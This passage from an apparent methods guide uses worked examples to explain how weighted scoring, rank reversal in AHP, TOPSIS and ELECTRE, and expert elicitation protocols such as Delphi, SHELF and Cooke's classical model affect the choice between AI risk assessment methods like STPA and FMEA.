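When two criteria measure nearly the same thing, that thing gets double weight. If the team weights its three criteria equally, FMEA leads STPA by 3.33 to 3.0. The team then adds a fourth criterion, "finds emergent behaviour", on which both methods score exactly as they did on interaction hazards, and again weights all the criteria equally. Interaction hazards now count for half of the total under two names, and STPA leads by 3.5 to 3.0, even though the team has learned nothing new about either method. Adding up the ticks in Shefa and Topcu's overlapping rows carries the same risk.

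The value of one criterion can also depend on the score on another. A manager asked to weigh repeatability might say "it depends", because repeatability matters a lot if a method finds interaction hazards but very little if it reliably misses them. Government Analysis Function treats "it depends" as a warning sign, because a weighted sum assumes that the trade-off between two criteria stays the same whatever the score on a third. The simplest fix is to redefine the criteria, for example by replacing these two with the number of interaction hazards that two analysts both find.

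"Low effort" raises a different problem because effort is a cost. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to keep costs out of the weighted score and compare them with the total benefit afterwards. If the team removes effort and keeps the other two weights in proportion, STPA gets 4.0, quantitative modelling 3.0 and FMEA 2.7. FMEA drops to last because much of its original score came from requiring little effort. The managers can then ask whether STPA's advantage is worth the extra weeks of work, which is probably closer to the decision they have to make.

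The ranking also depends on the scores. A scale from 1 to 5 often records only an order, in this case that STPA finds more interaction hazards than quantitative modelling, which finds more than FMEA. But the weighted sum also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so the step from 3 to 5 counts twice as much as the step from 2 to 3. Scoring FMEA, quantitative modelling and STPA 2, 3 and 4 instead of 2, 3 and 5 keeps the same order but produces the tie between FMEA and STPA. Scores of 2, 4 and 5 also keep the order, but they raise quantitative modelling from last place to level with FMEA. An analyst who knows only the order has no grounds for choosing among these sets of scores.

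One remedy is to define each level by something countable, such as the share of a known set of hazards that the method found, and then ask the managers how much they value each step between levels. Another is to treat the scores as ordinal, meaning that they show only which level is higher, not by how much. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists SMAA-O, a variant of acceptability analysis for ordinal criteria.

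### The same data under different rules

The weighted sum is one of many aggregation rules. Another compares two methods criterion by criterion and adds up the weights of the criteria on which each scores higher, ignoring the margins. If interaction hazards get a weight of 0.45 in the invented example and the other criteria split the rest equally, the weighted sum ranks STPA first, by 3.35 to 3.10. The head-to-head rule ranks FMEA first, because it scores higher on criteria worth 0.55, against STPA's 0.45. The team has to decide for itself whether STPA's three-point advantage on one criterion should count for more than FMEA's two-point advantages on the others, ideally before it sees which method comes out ahead.

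Popularity is a poor guide to the right rule. *Popular MCDA Methods* finds that the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is the most prominent MCDA method, and links prominence to memorable acronyms and early adoption.

Banu, Hoseyni and Cordiner (2026), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methodologies Applied to Hazard and Operability Studies*, used AHP, PROMETHEE and TOPSIS to rank the same 20 safety recommendations from a HAZOP of a hypothetical gas terminal. TOPSIS ranks options by their distance from an ideal best and an ideal worst. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranks in their comparison table give a correlation of 0.94 between AHP and TOPSIS but only 0.06 between AHP and PROMETHEE. The most extreme case is recommendation 18, a low-pressure alarm, which came 20th under AHP, 18th under TOPSIS and first under PROMETHEE.

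Neither number supports the conclusion that the rule decides the result. All three rules worked from a single column of figures, the AHP weights. With one column, ranking by distance from the best figure gives the same order as ranking by the figures themselves, so TOPSIS had to agree with AHP. It matches the detailed AHP table on all 20 recommendations, and the correlation is only 0.94 because the comparison table gives slightly different AHP ranks. PROMETHEE should also have agreed, since it is meant to express a stronger preference where one option has a larger advantage, but the published preferences show the opposite pattern. Recommendation 1, which has by far the largest weight, gets a preference of between 1.0 and 1.8 over each of the others, while recommendation 18 gets 723 over recommendation 13, whose weight is almost identical. The most likely explanation is a calculation error.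 Running a second rule was still worthwhile, because a disagreement this large is a reason to check the spreadsheet.

Banu and colleagues also show how a quality check can alter the judgements it is meant to test. AHP's consistency ratio measures how much someone's pairwise comparisons contradict each other, and it should stay below 10%. Their first set of comparisons came out at 70%. They thought these judgements were appropriate, but toned them down until the ratio was 9%, which moved the comparisons further from what they believed. The largest weight fell from 0.29 to 0.12. When they later scored the three rules themselves, AHP and TOPSIS tied at 16 points, and they named AHP the best.

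*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) used ten MCDA methods and real data to choose between techniques for explaining a model's predictions. In a case on detecting hateful images, 70 respondents had rated three techniques, and all ten methods ranked them in the same order. In a medical case, nine of the ten methods put the same technique first. A third case, on credit decisions, compared four techniques on 23 metrics. SHAP came first when the ten results were combined, with 29 points to LIME's 20. The researchers then tried 20 other sets of weights with each method. LIME came first in 81.5% of these 200 runs and SHAP in 15%, so they concluded that LIME was the more robust choice.

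The way they changed the weights undermines that conclusion. They raised or lowered every weight by the same amount, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Large additions make all the weights nearly equal. Large subtractions reverse the priorities, and in eight of the 20 sets of weights, the metric that originally had the most weight ended up with the least. Those eight sets account for 73 of LIME's 163 first places. Under the two smallest changes, SHAP came first in 18 of 20 runs. So SHAP's lead is fairly stable if the original weights are roughly right, but LIME comes first if they are badly wrong or if all the metrics matter about equally. Readers therefore need to know which weights a sensitivity analysis used before they can interpret its percentages.

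### What a sensitivity report should contain

A good report lets someone else redo the ranking and see what would overturn it. It lists every score with its source and the meaning of each level on the scale. It also lists the weights, the question used to obtain them, and any disagreement among respondents. For the leader and the runner-up, it states the switching weight and the smallest change in a score that would produce a tie. If it includes acceptability percentages, it explains which weights the analyst drew from and why. It also gives the result under at least one other aggregation rule. The Government Analysis Function suggests changing inputs one at a time to find the influential ones, then changing them in combination, because several small errors can add up. In the invented example, raising both of FMEA's 4s to 5 produces a tie, but raising only one does not.

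Two sentences can cover most of this for managers: "STPA leads FMEA by half a point. It loses that lead if interaction hazards get less than 40% of the weight, or if its score on them, which is 5 in one analyst's opinion, should be below 4."

Even a ranking that passes all these tests can be wrong. An analyst who admires STPA and gives it 5 on everything will get a ranking that no choice of weights can overturn. Milder bias is harder to spot. If all the scores on interaction hazards come from the same few papers, they may share the same bias, and shifting each score a little at random will not reveal it. Suppose the analyst assumes that STPA's score on these hazards could be 4 or 5, but this company's own analysts, new to the method, would achieve only a 2. All three of STPA's scores would then be 2, so its total would be 2.0 whatever the weights, never higher than FMEA's. The simulation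 would not have included a 2, so the team could discover this only by having its analysts use STPA and counting the hazards they found.

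## Why can adding one more method reorder the others?

Under several popular ranking rules, adding or removing a method can reverse the order of two others, even if nobody changes a weight or a score. Decision analysts use the term rank reversal for a change in the order of existing options caused by something that should not matter. It can happen whenever a rule scores each option relative to the others on the list.

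### How AHP turns comparisons into priorities

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the analyst compares the options two at a time on each criterion and says how many times better one is than the other. Mazurek and Calvo (2025) describe the calculation in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*. The answers fill a square table in which $c_{ij}$ is the strength of option $i$ relative to option $j$, and $c_{ji}$ is $1/c_{ij}$. The analyst derives the options' priorities from either the table's principal eigenvector (Saaty's choice) or the geometric mean of each row, then scales them to add up to 1. Comparing the criteria in the same way gives their weights. An option's final priority is the weighted sum of its priorities on the separate criteria.

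Suppose an analyst judges STPA twice as good as quantitative modelling at finding interaction hazards, and quantitative modelling twice as good as FMEA. To be consistent, the analyst should then call STPA four times as good as FMEA, which gives priorities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. People rarely manage this across a whole table, and the consistency ratio, which should stay below 0.10, measures how far they fall short:

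$$CR = \frac{\lambda_{max} - n}{(n-1)\,RI}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda_{max}$ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals $n$ if the judgements are perfectly consistent. $RI$ is the average value of $(\lambda_{max}-n)/(n-1)$ for tables filled in at random. An analyst who called STPA three times as good as FMEA would get about 0.01, which is acceptable. An analyst who called them equally good would get about 0.2 and should revisit the judgements.

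### A copy that unseats the winner

In *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, Belton and Gear (1983) pointed out a problem that this check misses. In their example, three criteria have equal weight, and option D is an exact copy of option B.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Priority without D | Priority with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
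| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.289 |

B ranks ahead of A until D, a copy of B, is added, and then A ranks ahead of both. The order changes because priorities must sum to 1, so every rating is divided by its column total. Without D, the totals for the first two criteria are both 11. B's eight-point lead on criterion 1 and A's eight-point lead on criterion 2 are each worth 8/11, so they cancel, and B wins through its one-point lead on criterion 3. D adds 9 to the first total but only 1 to the second. B's lead on criterion 1 is now worth 8/20, or 0.40, while A's lead on criterion 2 is worth 8/12, or 0.67.

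Adding D in effect changed the weights. A point on criterion 1 used to count as much as a point on criterion 2, and now it counts for 60% as much, although nobody chose that change. If you add up the ratings instead, B beats A by 19 to 18 with or without D. The consistency ratio is zero in both versions because every comparison is an exact ratio of two ratings.

Lists of AI risk assessment methods contain many near-duplicates. FMECA is FMEA with ratings, a bow-tie diagram contains a fault tree, and Carlucci and colleagues shortlisted both STPA and its relative STECA. Adding a near-duplicate can change the ranking of the other methods, as the previous section's invented scores show. STPA scored 5, 2 and 2 for interaction hazards, repeatability and low effort, FMEA scored 2, 4 and 4, and quantitative modelling scored 3, 3 and 1, with half the weight on interaction hazards. Dividing each score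 by its column total, as AHP does, puts STPA ahead of FMEA by 0.377 to 0.354. If the team adds a variant of STPA with the same scores, FMEA takes the lead by 0.269 to 0.268. A second variant widens the lead to 0.218 against 0.209. An analyst who lists every variant of STPA to be thorough could therefore put FMEA ahead.

### TOPSIS and the moving worst point

TOPSIS has a similar weakness. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, go through the steps. The analyst rescales the scores on each criterion, multiplies them by the weights, and builds two imaginary options. One combines the best value found on every criterion, and the other combines the worst. If $d_{best}$ and $d_{worst}$ are an option's straight-line distances from these two points, its closeness score is

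$$S = \frac{d_{worst}}{d_{best} + d_{worst}}$$

and the highest score wins. The other options affect this score twice, because they determine both the rescaling and the two reference points.

Costa and colleagues give an example with ten options and four equally weighted criteria. Option A5 comes first, A4 second with 0.637, A7 third with 0.618, and A8 last. A8 has the lowest score on three of the four criteria, so it sets the worst point on those three. If you delete A8 and recalculate, A7 moves ahead of A4 by 0.490 to 0.487. A7's main advantage over A4 is a 15-point lead on the fourth criterion. Deleting A8 shrinks the range of scores on that criterion from 77 points to 48, so the same 15 points count for more. Adding an option that beats all the others on some criterion would move the ideal point and could cause the same kind of swap.

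Under TOPSIS, keeping a hopeless candidate on the list for completeness can change which of two serious candidates ranks higher.

### Five types and three tests

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, list five types of reversal from the research literature.

| Type | What the analyst does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds or removes an irrelevant option | The final order changes |
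| 2 | Replaces a losing option with a worse one | The winner changes |
| 3 | Adds or removes an irrelevant option | Preferences become circular: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| 4 | Splits the problem into smaller ones | The small rankings conflict with the overall one |
| 5 | Removes a criterion on which all options tie | The final order changes |

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) reports Type 5 reversals, in which dropping a criterion on which all the methods tie changes their order, in AHP hierarchies with more than one level. This can't happen in a weighted sum with a single list of criteria, provided the other weights keep their proportions. Suppose the software team gives half the weight to low effort and half to "quality of findings", which it splits equally between interaction hazards and clear reports. All the methods tie on clear reports, and FMEA leads STPA by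 2.5 to 2.25 on the other two criteria. If the team deletes clear reports as useless, interaction hazards get all the weight for quality of findings. Their weight doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and STPA leads by 3.5 to 3.0.

Mazurek and Calvo add a further kind, in which the options and criteria stay the same. Astronauts compared 20 features of a planned lunar station for NASA, marking only which of each pair was more important. NASA's analysts then coded "more important" as 2. For the first six features, that puts trash removal just above a room table, by 0.163 to 0.162. If "more important" counts as 6, the table comes out ahead, by 0.147 to 0.137. Priorities from geometric means leave the two tied at every value. The example is less alarming than it sounds, since with a 6 the consistency ratio is about 0.6, far over the limit. But it does show that a number chosen for convenience can settle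 a close call. (Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, use "rank reversal" in yet another sense, for weights that contradict one of the analyst's own pairwise judgements.)

Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, proposed three tests that an analyst can run on any ranking rule:

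1. Rank the options, replace one of the losers with a worse version, and rank them again. The same option should come first.
2. Rank every pair of options separately, with the same criteria and weights. The results should contain no circles. Six methods make 15 pairs.
3. Combine the results for the pairs into one overall ranking. It should match the original.

They applied the tests to two versions of ELECTRE, a family of rules that starts by comparing each pair of options to see whether there is a strong enough case that one is at least as good as the other. In one problem, choosing a site for a wastewater plant in Ireland, site A2 ranked first and A5 second. When they lowered the third-placed site, A3, by one point on all seven criteria, A5 rose to tie with A2, although the scores of both were unchanged. In simulations with 10,000 random problems of each size, reversals generally became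 more common as the number of options grew, which is a reason to be wary of long lists.

### How often it happens

Cabral and colleagues automated the three tests and ran them on 27 combinations of a ranking procedure and a dataset, which they reproduced from 20 published methods. The methods' inventors had chosen these examples to showcase their work.

| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The winner survives when a loser gets worse | 26 (96.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
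| Pairwise results contain no circles | 23 (85.2%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| The recombined ranking matches the original | 14 (51.9%) | 13 (48.1%) |

Four of the 13 failures on the last test were automatic, because a procedure that produces circular pairwise rankings cannot pass it. In the other nine, the pairwise rankings formed a coherent order, but it differed from the order the same procedure gave when it ranked all the options together. Cabral and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that many procedures, like AHP and TOPSIS, calculate their scaling or reference points from every option on the list.

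A safety team that needs only a winner can discount much of the 48.1%, because a procedure fails that test if any option changes place, even if only fifth and sixth swap. In a separate case, Cabral and colleagues used TOPSIS to rank nine cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin stayed first in every trial of the first test, but the three just below it formed a circle, in which the first ranked above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. This would not have affected someone who wanted only the best, but someone who planned to buy the top three would have had to rely on an arbitrary order.

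However, the 96.3% offers only limited reassurance. The first test makes a losing option somewhat worse, by no more than roughly its distance from the next option down, but never adds an option, so it misses the clone problem. In Belton and Gear's example, B stays first when all of C's ratings are halved but loses first place when D is added. Cabral and colleagues have written a separate check for clones, but left a detailed treatment of it for later. Wang and Triantaphyllou also warn that passing the first test once does not prove a method is immune, since a different loser or a bigger drop might still change the winner. The 27 worked examples are also not a random sample of the rankings that organisations produce.

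The safety team can run a more relevant test on its own spreadsheet. One at a time, it deletes each losing method, then adds a copy of each method, and checks whether the winner changes. For six methods, that takes 11 reruns.

### Is a reversal a mistake?

Wang and Triantaphyllou think an effective method should not produce reversals. This view rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella write that reversal clearly contradicts this principle, and cite one critic who considers AHP's scaling step a mathematical error.

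Saaty and his co-author Luis Vargas defended reversal as legitimate. In Mazurek and Calvo's summary, they argued that changing the set of options may change the context of the decision. This is sometimes true. Someone who values a painting for being unique will value it less when a second copy turns up. A new option can also provide information. If a new method finds twice as many interaction hazards as STPA, the managers may realise they had been too easily impressed by STPA and revise their priorities.

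The defence works poorly for clones of a risk assessment method. STPA finds the same hazards in the coding agent whether or not the spreadsheet also includes a variant of STPA. Even when the managers do learn something from a new method, they should change the weights themselves and be able to say why, whereas in Belton and Gear's example the change comes from the division alone.

Another reply to the critics is that there may be no correct order to preserve. Figueira and Roy (2009) answered Wang and Triantaphyllou in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"* by proposing a different way to interpret ELECTRE's results. In this view, which Cabral and colleagues call constructivist, a decision aid helps people form preferences, and there is no "true" ranking to uncover. Changes in the ranking then reflect how little the data can settle, especially when the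 scores show only an order.

The constructivist view seems right about the weights, since nobody can discover how much a company ought to care about effort. But the choice between risk assessment methods also depends on which hazards each method finds when the company's analysts use it, and that question has a true answer. The view also doesn't help a team that can use only one method and whose choice depends on how many variants somebody happened to list. At most, it supports reporting a near-tie as a near-tie. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal is undesirable and does not by itself invalidate AHP, but that users have to identify the situations in which AHP is suitable. Choosing from a long list of overlapping methods does not seem to be one of those situations.

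Hamel and Kostner (2024), in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, find reversals useful. They note that some type of reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method, including their own. Their method counts how many options a candidate matches or beats under the weights that suit it least. In one of their examples, adding five options that are all worse than one candidate raises its count from 1 to 6, past a rival that stays at 2. They take this as a sign that the rival may be unusual rather than bad. Adding weak versions of FMEA to a list would likewise push FMEA up under their method, whereas adding exact copies of STPA under AHP pushed STPA down.

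### Remedies and what they cost

In AHP's "ideal mode", the analyst divides each rating by the best rating on that criterion instead of by the total. B then beats A by 0.704 to 0.667, and adding D doesn't change these scores because the best ratings stay the same. But a new option can still cause a reversal if it sets a new best rating on a criterion. Suppose option E is a third better than B on criterion 1 and as weak as C on the others. E scores only 0.407, but adding it puts A ahead of B, 0.657 to 0.620.

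A more complete remedy is to define the scales independently of the methods being compared. For example, a method can be scored by the share of a known set of hazards it found, as the previous section suggested, because that share doesn't depend on the other methods. A plain weighted sum of such scores can't reverse the order of two methods when the list changes, as long as the weights stay the same. In the software team's example, STPA still scores 3.5 and FMEA 3.0 whatever methods the team adds.

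The drawback is that someone has to choose the ends of the scale, and this choice can also change which option ranks first. In their TOPSIS example, Costa and colleagues set a floor of 20 on every criterion, excluded A8 for falling below it, and used the best observed scores as the ceiling. A7 rose from third to first, and A5 fell from first to third. The floor caused this swap rather than the exclusion of A8, since A5 stays first if you merely delete A8. With a floor of 45, which still excludes only A8, A5 would be first again. Costa and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the natural limits for many criteria. When a new option falls outside the chosen limits, the analyst must either discard it or move the limits, and moving them could bring the reversals back.

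Swing weighting, which the previous section recommended, needs particular care because it often uses scales that run from the worst candidate to the best. On such scales, STPA led FMEA by 58 to 50. Suppose the team adds a cut-down FMEA that matches the full version on repeatability and effort but scores only 1 on interaction hazards. Nobody would choose it over the full version, but it lowers the bottom of the interaction scale from 2 to 1. This raises the full FMEA's score on that scale from 0 to 25, and it now leads STPA by 62.5 to 58.3.

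The weights are now out of date, because the managers gave 100 points to a swing from 2 to 5 and the scale has since changed to run from 1 to 5. If they value each step equally, the longer swing should get 133 points, which puts STPA ahead again by 64 to 57. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes the same kind of link between scaling and weights to fix reversals in AHP. Adjusting the weights works, but the team has to revisit them whenever the ends of a scale move.

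Wang and Triantaphyllou report that rules which multiply scores are immune to most of these irregularities. In Belton and Gear's example, B's ratings multiply to 81 and A's to 72, and dividing a column by any total shrinks both products by the same factor, so B stays ahead. But multiplying requires scores that are true ratios, so that a 4 means twice as good as a 2, and ratings from 1 to 5 seldom meet that requirement. A single zero also makes a method's whole product zero. Munier (2016), in *A New Approach to the Rank Reversal Phenomenon in MCDM*, argues that a method based on linear programming is immune too.

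Immunity to this reordering is only a modest advantage, though. Ranking the methods alphabetically passes all three of Wang and Triantaphyllou's tests, and adding a method never changes the relative order of those already on the list.

The easiest approach for AI methods is probably to tidy the list before scoring anything. Mazurek and Calvo advise analysts to screen for near-duplicates or group them. The software team could enter STPA and its variants as one candidate, choose among the families, and compare the variants only if that family wins. Someone still has to decide which methods are similar enough to group. STPA and STECA share a theory of how accidents happen, but STECA works from a written description of a planned system, which may matter a great deal to a team whose agent does not exist yet. The team should also pick one variant to represent the family and use its scores, because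 combining the best score on each criterion from different variants would describe a method nobody can use.

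## Can a panel of experts give better scores than one analyst?

Merging near-duplicate methods doesn't make the scores more accurate. In the software team's example, one analyst gave STPA a 5 for interaction hazards, and STPA would lose its lead over FMEA if that score should have been below 4. The team could ask several experts instead.

How much this helps depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's score is typically off by one point (a standard deviation of 1), and the correlation between any two experts' errors is $\rho$. The average of $n$ experts is then typically off by

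$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

points. With five experts and unrelated errors, that is 0.45. If $\rho$ is 0.5, perhaps because the experts took the same course and read the same papers, it is 0.77, and a thousand experts would only bring it down to 0.71.

Relying on one expert is risky, though. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reviewed 33 applications of a protocol that tests experts on questions with known answers. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning roughly that the truth fell outside their stated ranges about as often as they said it would. This evidence comes from outside AI, from studies for clients including Public Health Canada and the US Environmental Protection Agency. But AI specialists get little feedback on their own risk estimates, so it would be surprising if they did much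 better.

### Three ways to run a panel

Pooling opinions in a meeting can go wrong in several ways, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) list in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, a study of steel flows in the United States. Strong personalities dominate, groups become overconfident or polarised, some people conceal their real views, and people with unique information fail to get it across. Anchoring makes this worse, because the first number anyone mentions tends to pull later ones towards it.

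The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, replaces a meeting with rounds of written answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe the steps in *Scalable Delphi*. Each expert reads the same briefing and independently writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and the outliers' reasoning. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. Alaga and colleagues propose Delphi as one way to apply their grading rubric for AI safety frameworks.

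Anonymity works well against dominant voices, since nobody knows which score came from the head of security. The private first round also keeps experts from anchoring on each other's scores. In later rounds, however, they may anchor on the summary and drift towards the middle without a good reason to change their scores.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make their own estimates, discuss them without aiming for consensus, and then estimate again. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. When they apply IDEA to AI risk, Murray and colleagues ask for four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two. Experts are less likely to give too narrow a range if they have to name both extremes and then say how likely the truth is to lie between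 them. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test the reasoning. A forceful speaker can still sway people during it, but nobody has to agree aloud, and a lone dissenter's number counts in the final average.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) does aim for an agreed answer. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, set out how a session runs:

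1. The facilitator trains the experts in probability and takes them through a practice problem.
2. The experts declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are using.
3. Each expert separately gives a minimum and maximum, then a median, then the two quartiles. Asking in this order is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.
4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's numbers and shows them all to the group.
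5. The group discusses the differences and settles on one distribution. The facilitator then explains what it implies, and the group adjusts it if the implications look wrong.

Experts who disagree strongly may never settle on one distribution. In SHELF, the facilitator therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence. An STPA trainer can answer that question without giving up the view that STPA is better. The declarations of interest also help, since the group knows who earns a living from which method. But the experts talk face to face, so SHELF relies more than Delphi does on the facilitator's ability to stop one person from dominating.

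All three protocols do little to correct errors that all the experts share. Discussion helps if one expert has seen STPA miss something and says so. But if everyone on the panel has read Leveson and Thomas's claims for STPA and nobody has tested them, the panel will probably converge on a high score. That agreement would look like confirmation, even though it all comes from one source.

### Testing the experts

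Roger Cooke's classical model includes a test of the experts. Along with the questions under study, the organiser asks seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts do not. In the steel study, a seed question could be what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period. For the software team, it could be how many hours a sister company's analysts spent on their last FMEA.

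For each question, an expert usually gives three values. The expert sees a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first value, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These values create four bins, and over many questions the truth should fall into them with shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Call these expected shares $p$ and the observed shares $s$. The gap between them is

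$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

which is zero for a perfect match. (An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.) With $N$ seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds $2NI$. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that this is the p-value of a standard statistical test. It is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

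Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Expert A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.014 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.83 |

For expert A,

$$I = 0.3\ln 6 + 0.3\ln 0.667 + 0.2\ln 0.444 + 0.2\ln 4 \approx 0.531$$

so $2NI$ is about 10.6, and the chance of exceeding that is 0.014. Half of the true values fell outside A's 90% ranges, when only one in ten should have. For expert B, $I$ is about 0.044 and $2NI$ about 0.89, which gives 0.83. B missed two out of ten, which is well within the range of luck.

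An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, and with ten questions the calibration score barely punishes this. If all ten true values fall inside the ranges, five on each side of the medians, the score is still 0.55. Cooke's model therefore also scores information, meaning how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' values and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of that range that bin $k$ takes up, the information on that question is

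$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the analyst averages this over the seed questions. Say the range runs from 0 to 100 on every question. Expert A always gives values as close together as 40, 50 and 60, which scores 1.15. Expert B's are more like 25, 50 and 75, which scores 0.37.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. The product is 0.016 for A and 0.30 for B, so A gets about 5% of the weight and B 95%, even though A's answers are three times as informative. Experts below a certain calibration score get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted panel, scored as if it were a single expert, the best combined score on the seed questions.

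The combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their three values directly is easier but can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the share of incidents that STPA would catch is 10% to 20%, and another's is 60% to 70%. Averaging the end points gives 35% to 45%, a narrow range that neither expert believes. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging experts' values this way failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies, while the best individual expert failed it in seven.

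Cooke's model doesn't require the experts to meet, so no one can dominate the discussion. It doesn't prevent anchoring, but an expert who anchors on bad numbers will tend to miss the seed questions and lose weight. A shared error shows up if every expert scores badly, but the weights can't correct it because they only divide influence among the people on the panel. The test can also miss an error that affects the real questions but not the seed questions.

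### Do the weights help?

Testing performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them favors those weights. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in 32. Colson and Cooke recount that Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights on other questions by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the analysis to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

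Cooke (2008) replied that analysts already routinely remove seed questions one at a time to check robustness. Colson and Cooke also argue that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. When the test leaves out a question that an expert got badly wrong, that expert's weight rises, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that same question.

Their own test used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to check them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two were equally good. The advantage came entirely from information: on the questions held back, the performance-weighted panels had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones but only about three quarters of their statistical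 accuracy.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the answer will be used. A sharper estimate helps someone who has to pick a single dose or budget. A safety team that wants to know whether STPA might do much worse than its reputation would probably prefer the wider, more accurate range. Cooke, who devised the model, co-wrote the most favourable study, which also introduced the index it used to compare the two approaches. That study is still by far the largest of these tests on recent, well-documented studies. All of this evidence comes from seed questions, because the true answers to the questions that the studies were commissioned to answer are seldom observed.

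Clemen also asked whether the weights reward honest answers to each question. The calibration score alone does not. With 20 questions, an expert could give 18 enormous ranges and two absurd ones, place the medians suitably, and get a perfect calibration score without knowing anything. The information score discourages this, and Colson and Cooke point out that the combined score rewards honesty in the long run, but a panel that meets once to answer ten questions does not reach the long run.

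Only one of the studies here compares Cooke's model directly with SHELF. Williams and colleagues used both to plan a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. SHELF did better than performance weights and equal weights, and all three did better than the individual experts. This was a single elicitation in medicine, so it supports using a panel more strongly than it supports using SHELF.

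The newest objection is that the chi-square calculation assumes the seed questions are independent, which they may not be. Suppose a team asks how many incidents of each of ten kinds coding agents caused last month, and a faulty model release had pushed up all ten numbers. Even a well-calibrated expert would then be too low on most of the questions, and the test would count that one mistake up to ten times. In Calleo's simulations with dependent questions, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

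The remedy is to estimate how many independent questions the seed questions are equivalent to. In three social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. For example, an expert whose 20 true values fall into the four bins as 4, 8, 6 and 2 gets a standard score of 0.07. If the 20 questions are equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the simplest correction raises the score to 0.23, which more than triples the expert's unscaled weight. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more of them can't raise the equivalent number above about 15.

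Calleo also checked how much this could matter in 45 published studies. In 29% to 44% of them, modest dependence moved more than 5% of the total weight between experts, so in most of the studies the weights hardly changed. The corrected scores also depend on assumptions about how the questions are related, and Calleo found that changing those assumptions changed the verdicts on individual experts.

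Equal weights look like the sensible default for the software team, because ten seed questions are too few to tell good experts apart reliably. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. A few seed questions are still worth asking, because the experts can learn how often their ranges miss the true value, and the team can find out if the whole panel is overconfident.

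### "Usability: 4 out of 5"

All of this assumes that the questions have true answers, but "How usable is this method, out of 5?" has none. If one expert gives FMEA a 4 and another gives it a 2, no later event can show who was right, so nobody can be calibrated on the question. A panel can still reveal the disagreement, and discussion may show that one expert was thinking about the software and the other about the training. But the average of their scores, 3, is no easier to check than either score.

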